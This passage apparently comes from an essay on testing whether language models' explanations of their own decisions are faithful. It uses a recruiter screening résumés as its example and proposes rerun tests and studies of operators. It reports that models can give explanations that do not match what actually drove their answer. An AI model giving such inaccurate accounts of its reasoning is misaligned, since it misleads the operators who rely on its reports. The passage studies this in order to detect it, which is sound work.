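A more specific question makes checking easier. The recruiter could ask what change to Neil's résumé would have got him an interview, then make that change and rerun the model several times. The rerun is essential because *Mind the Gap* found that the changes models suggest don't always alter their answer. If the model's answer is two more years of management experience, and adding them makes no difference, the recruiter has found a false citation.

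A single recruiter who reruns applications will detect only large effects. An attribute that shifts decisions by 3 or 4 points takes thousands of comparisons to detect, and if the model's explanations don't mention it, the recruiter has no reason to look for it. Only an organisation that can test the model on many applications is likely to find it.

It is also unclear how much self-reports change what operators believe. None of these experiments asked working recruiters, loan officers or clinicians which inputs they thought a model used, showed them its explanation and then asked again. Such before-and-after studies seem to be rare. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar study with LIME and the photographs of wolves, but their participants were students and the explanations were not the model's own words. A study of self-reports could give some operators the model's own explanation and others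 an equally plausible one from a different model, then change the inputs to test whether each group's beliefs were correct. If both groups were equally confident and equally wrong, the explanations would have convinced operators without helping them understand which inputs the model used.
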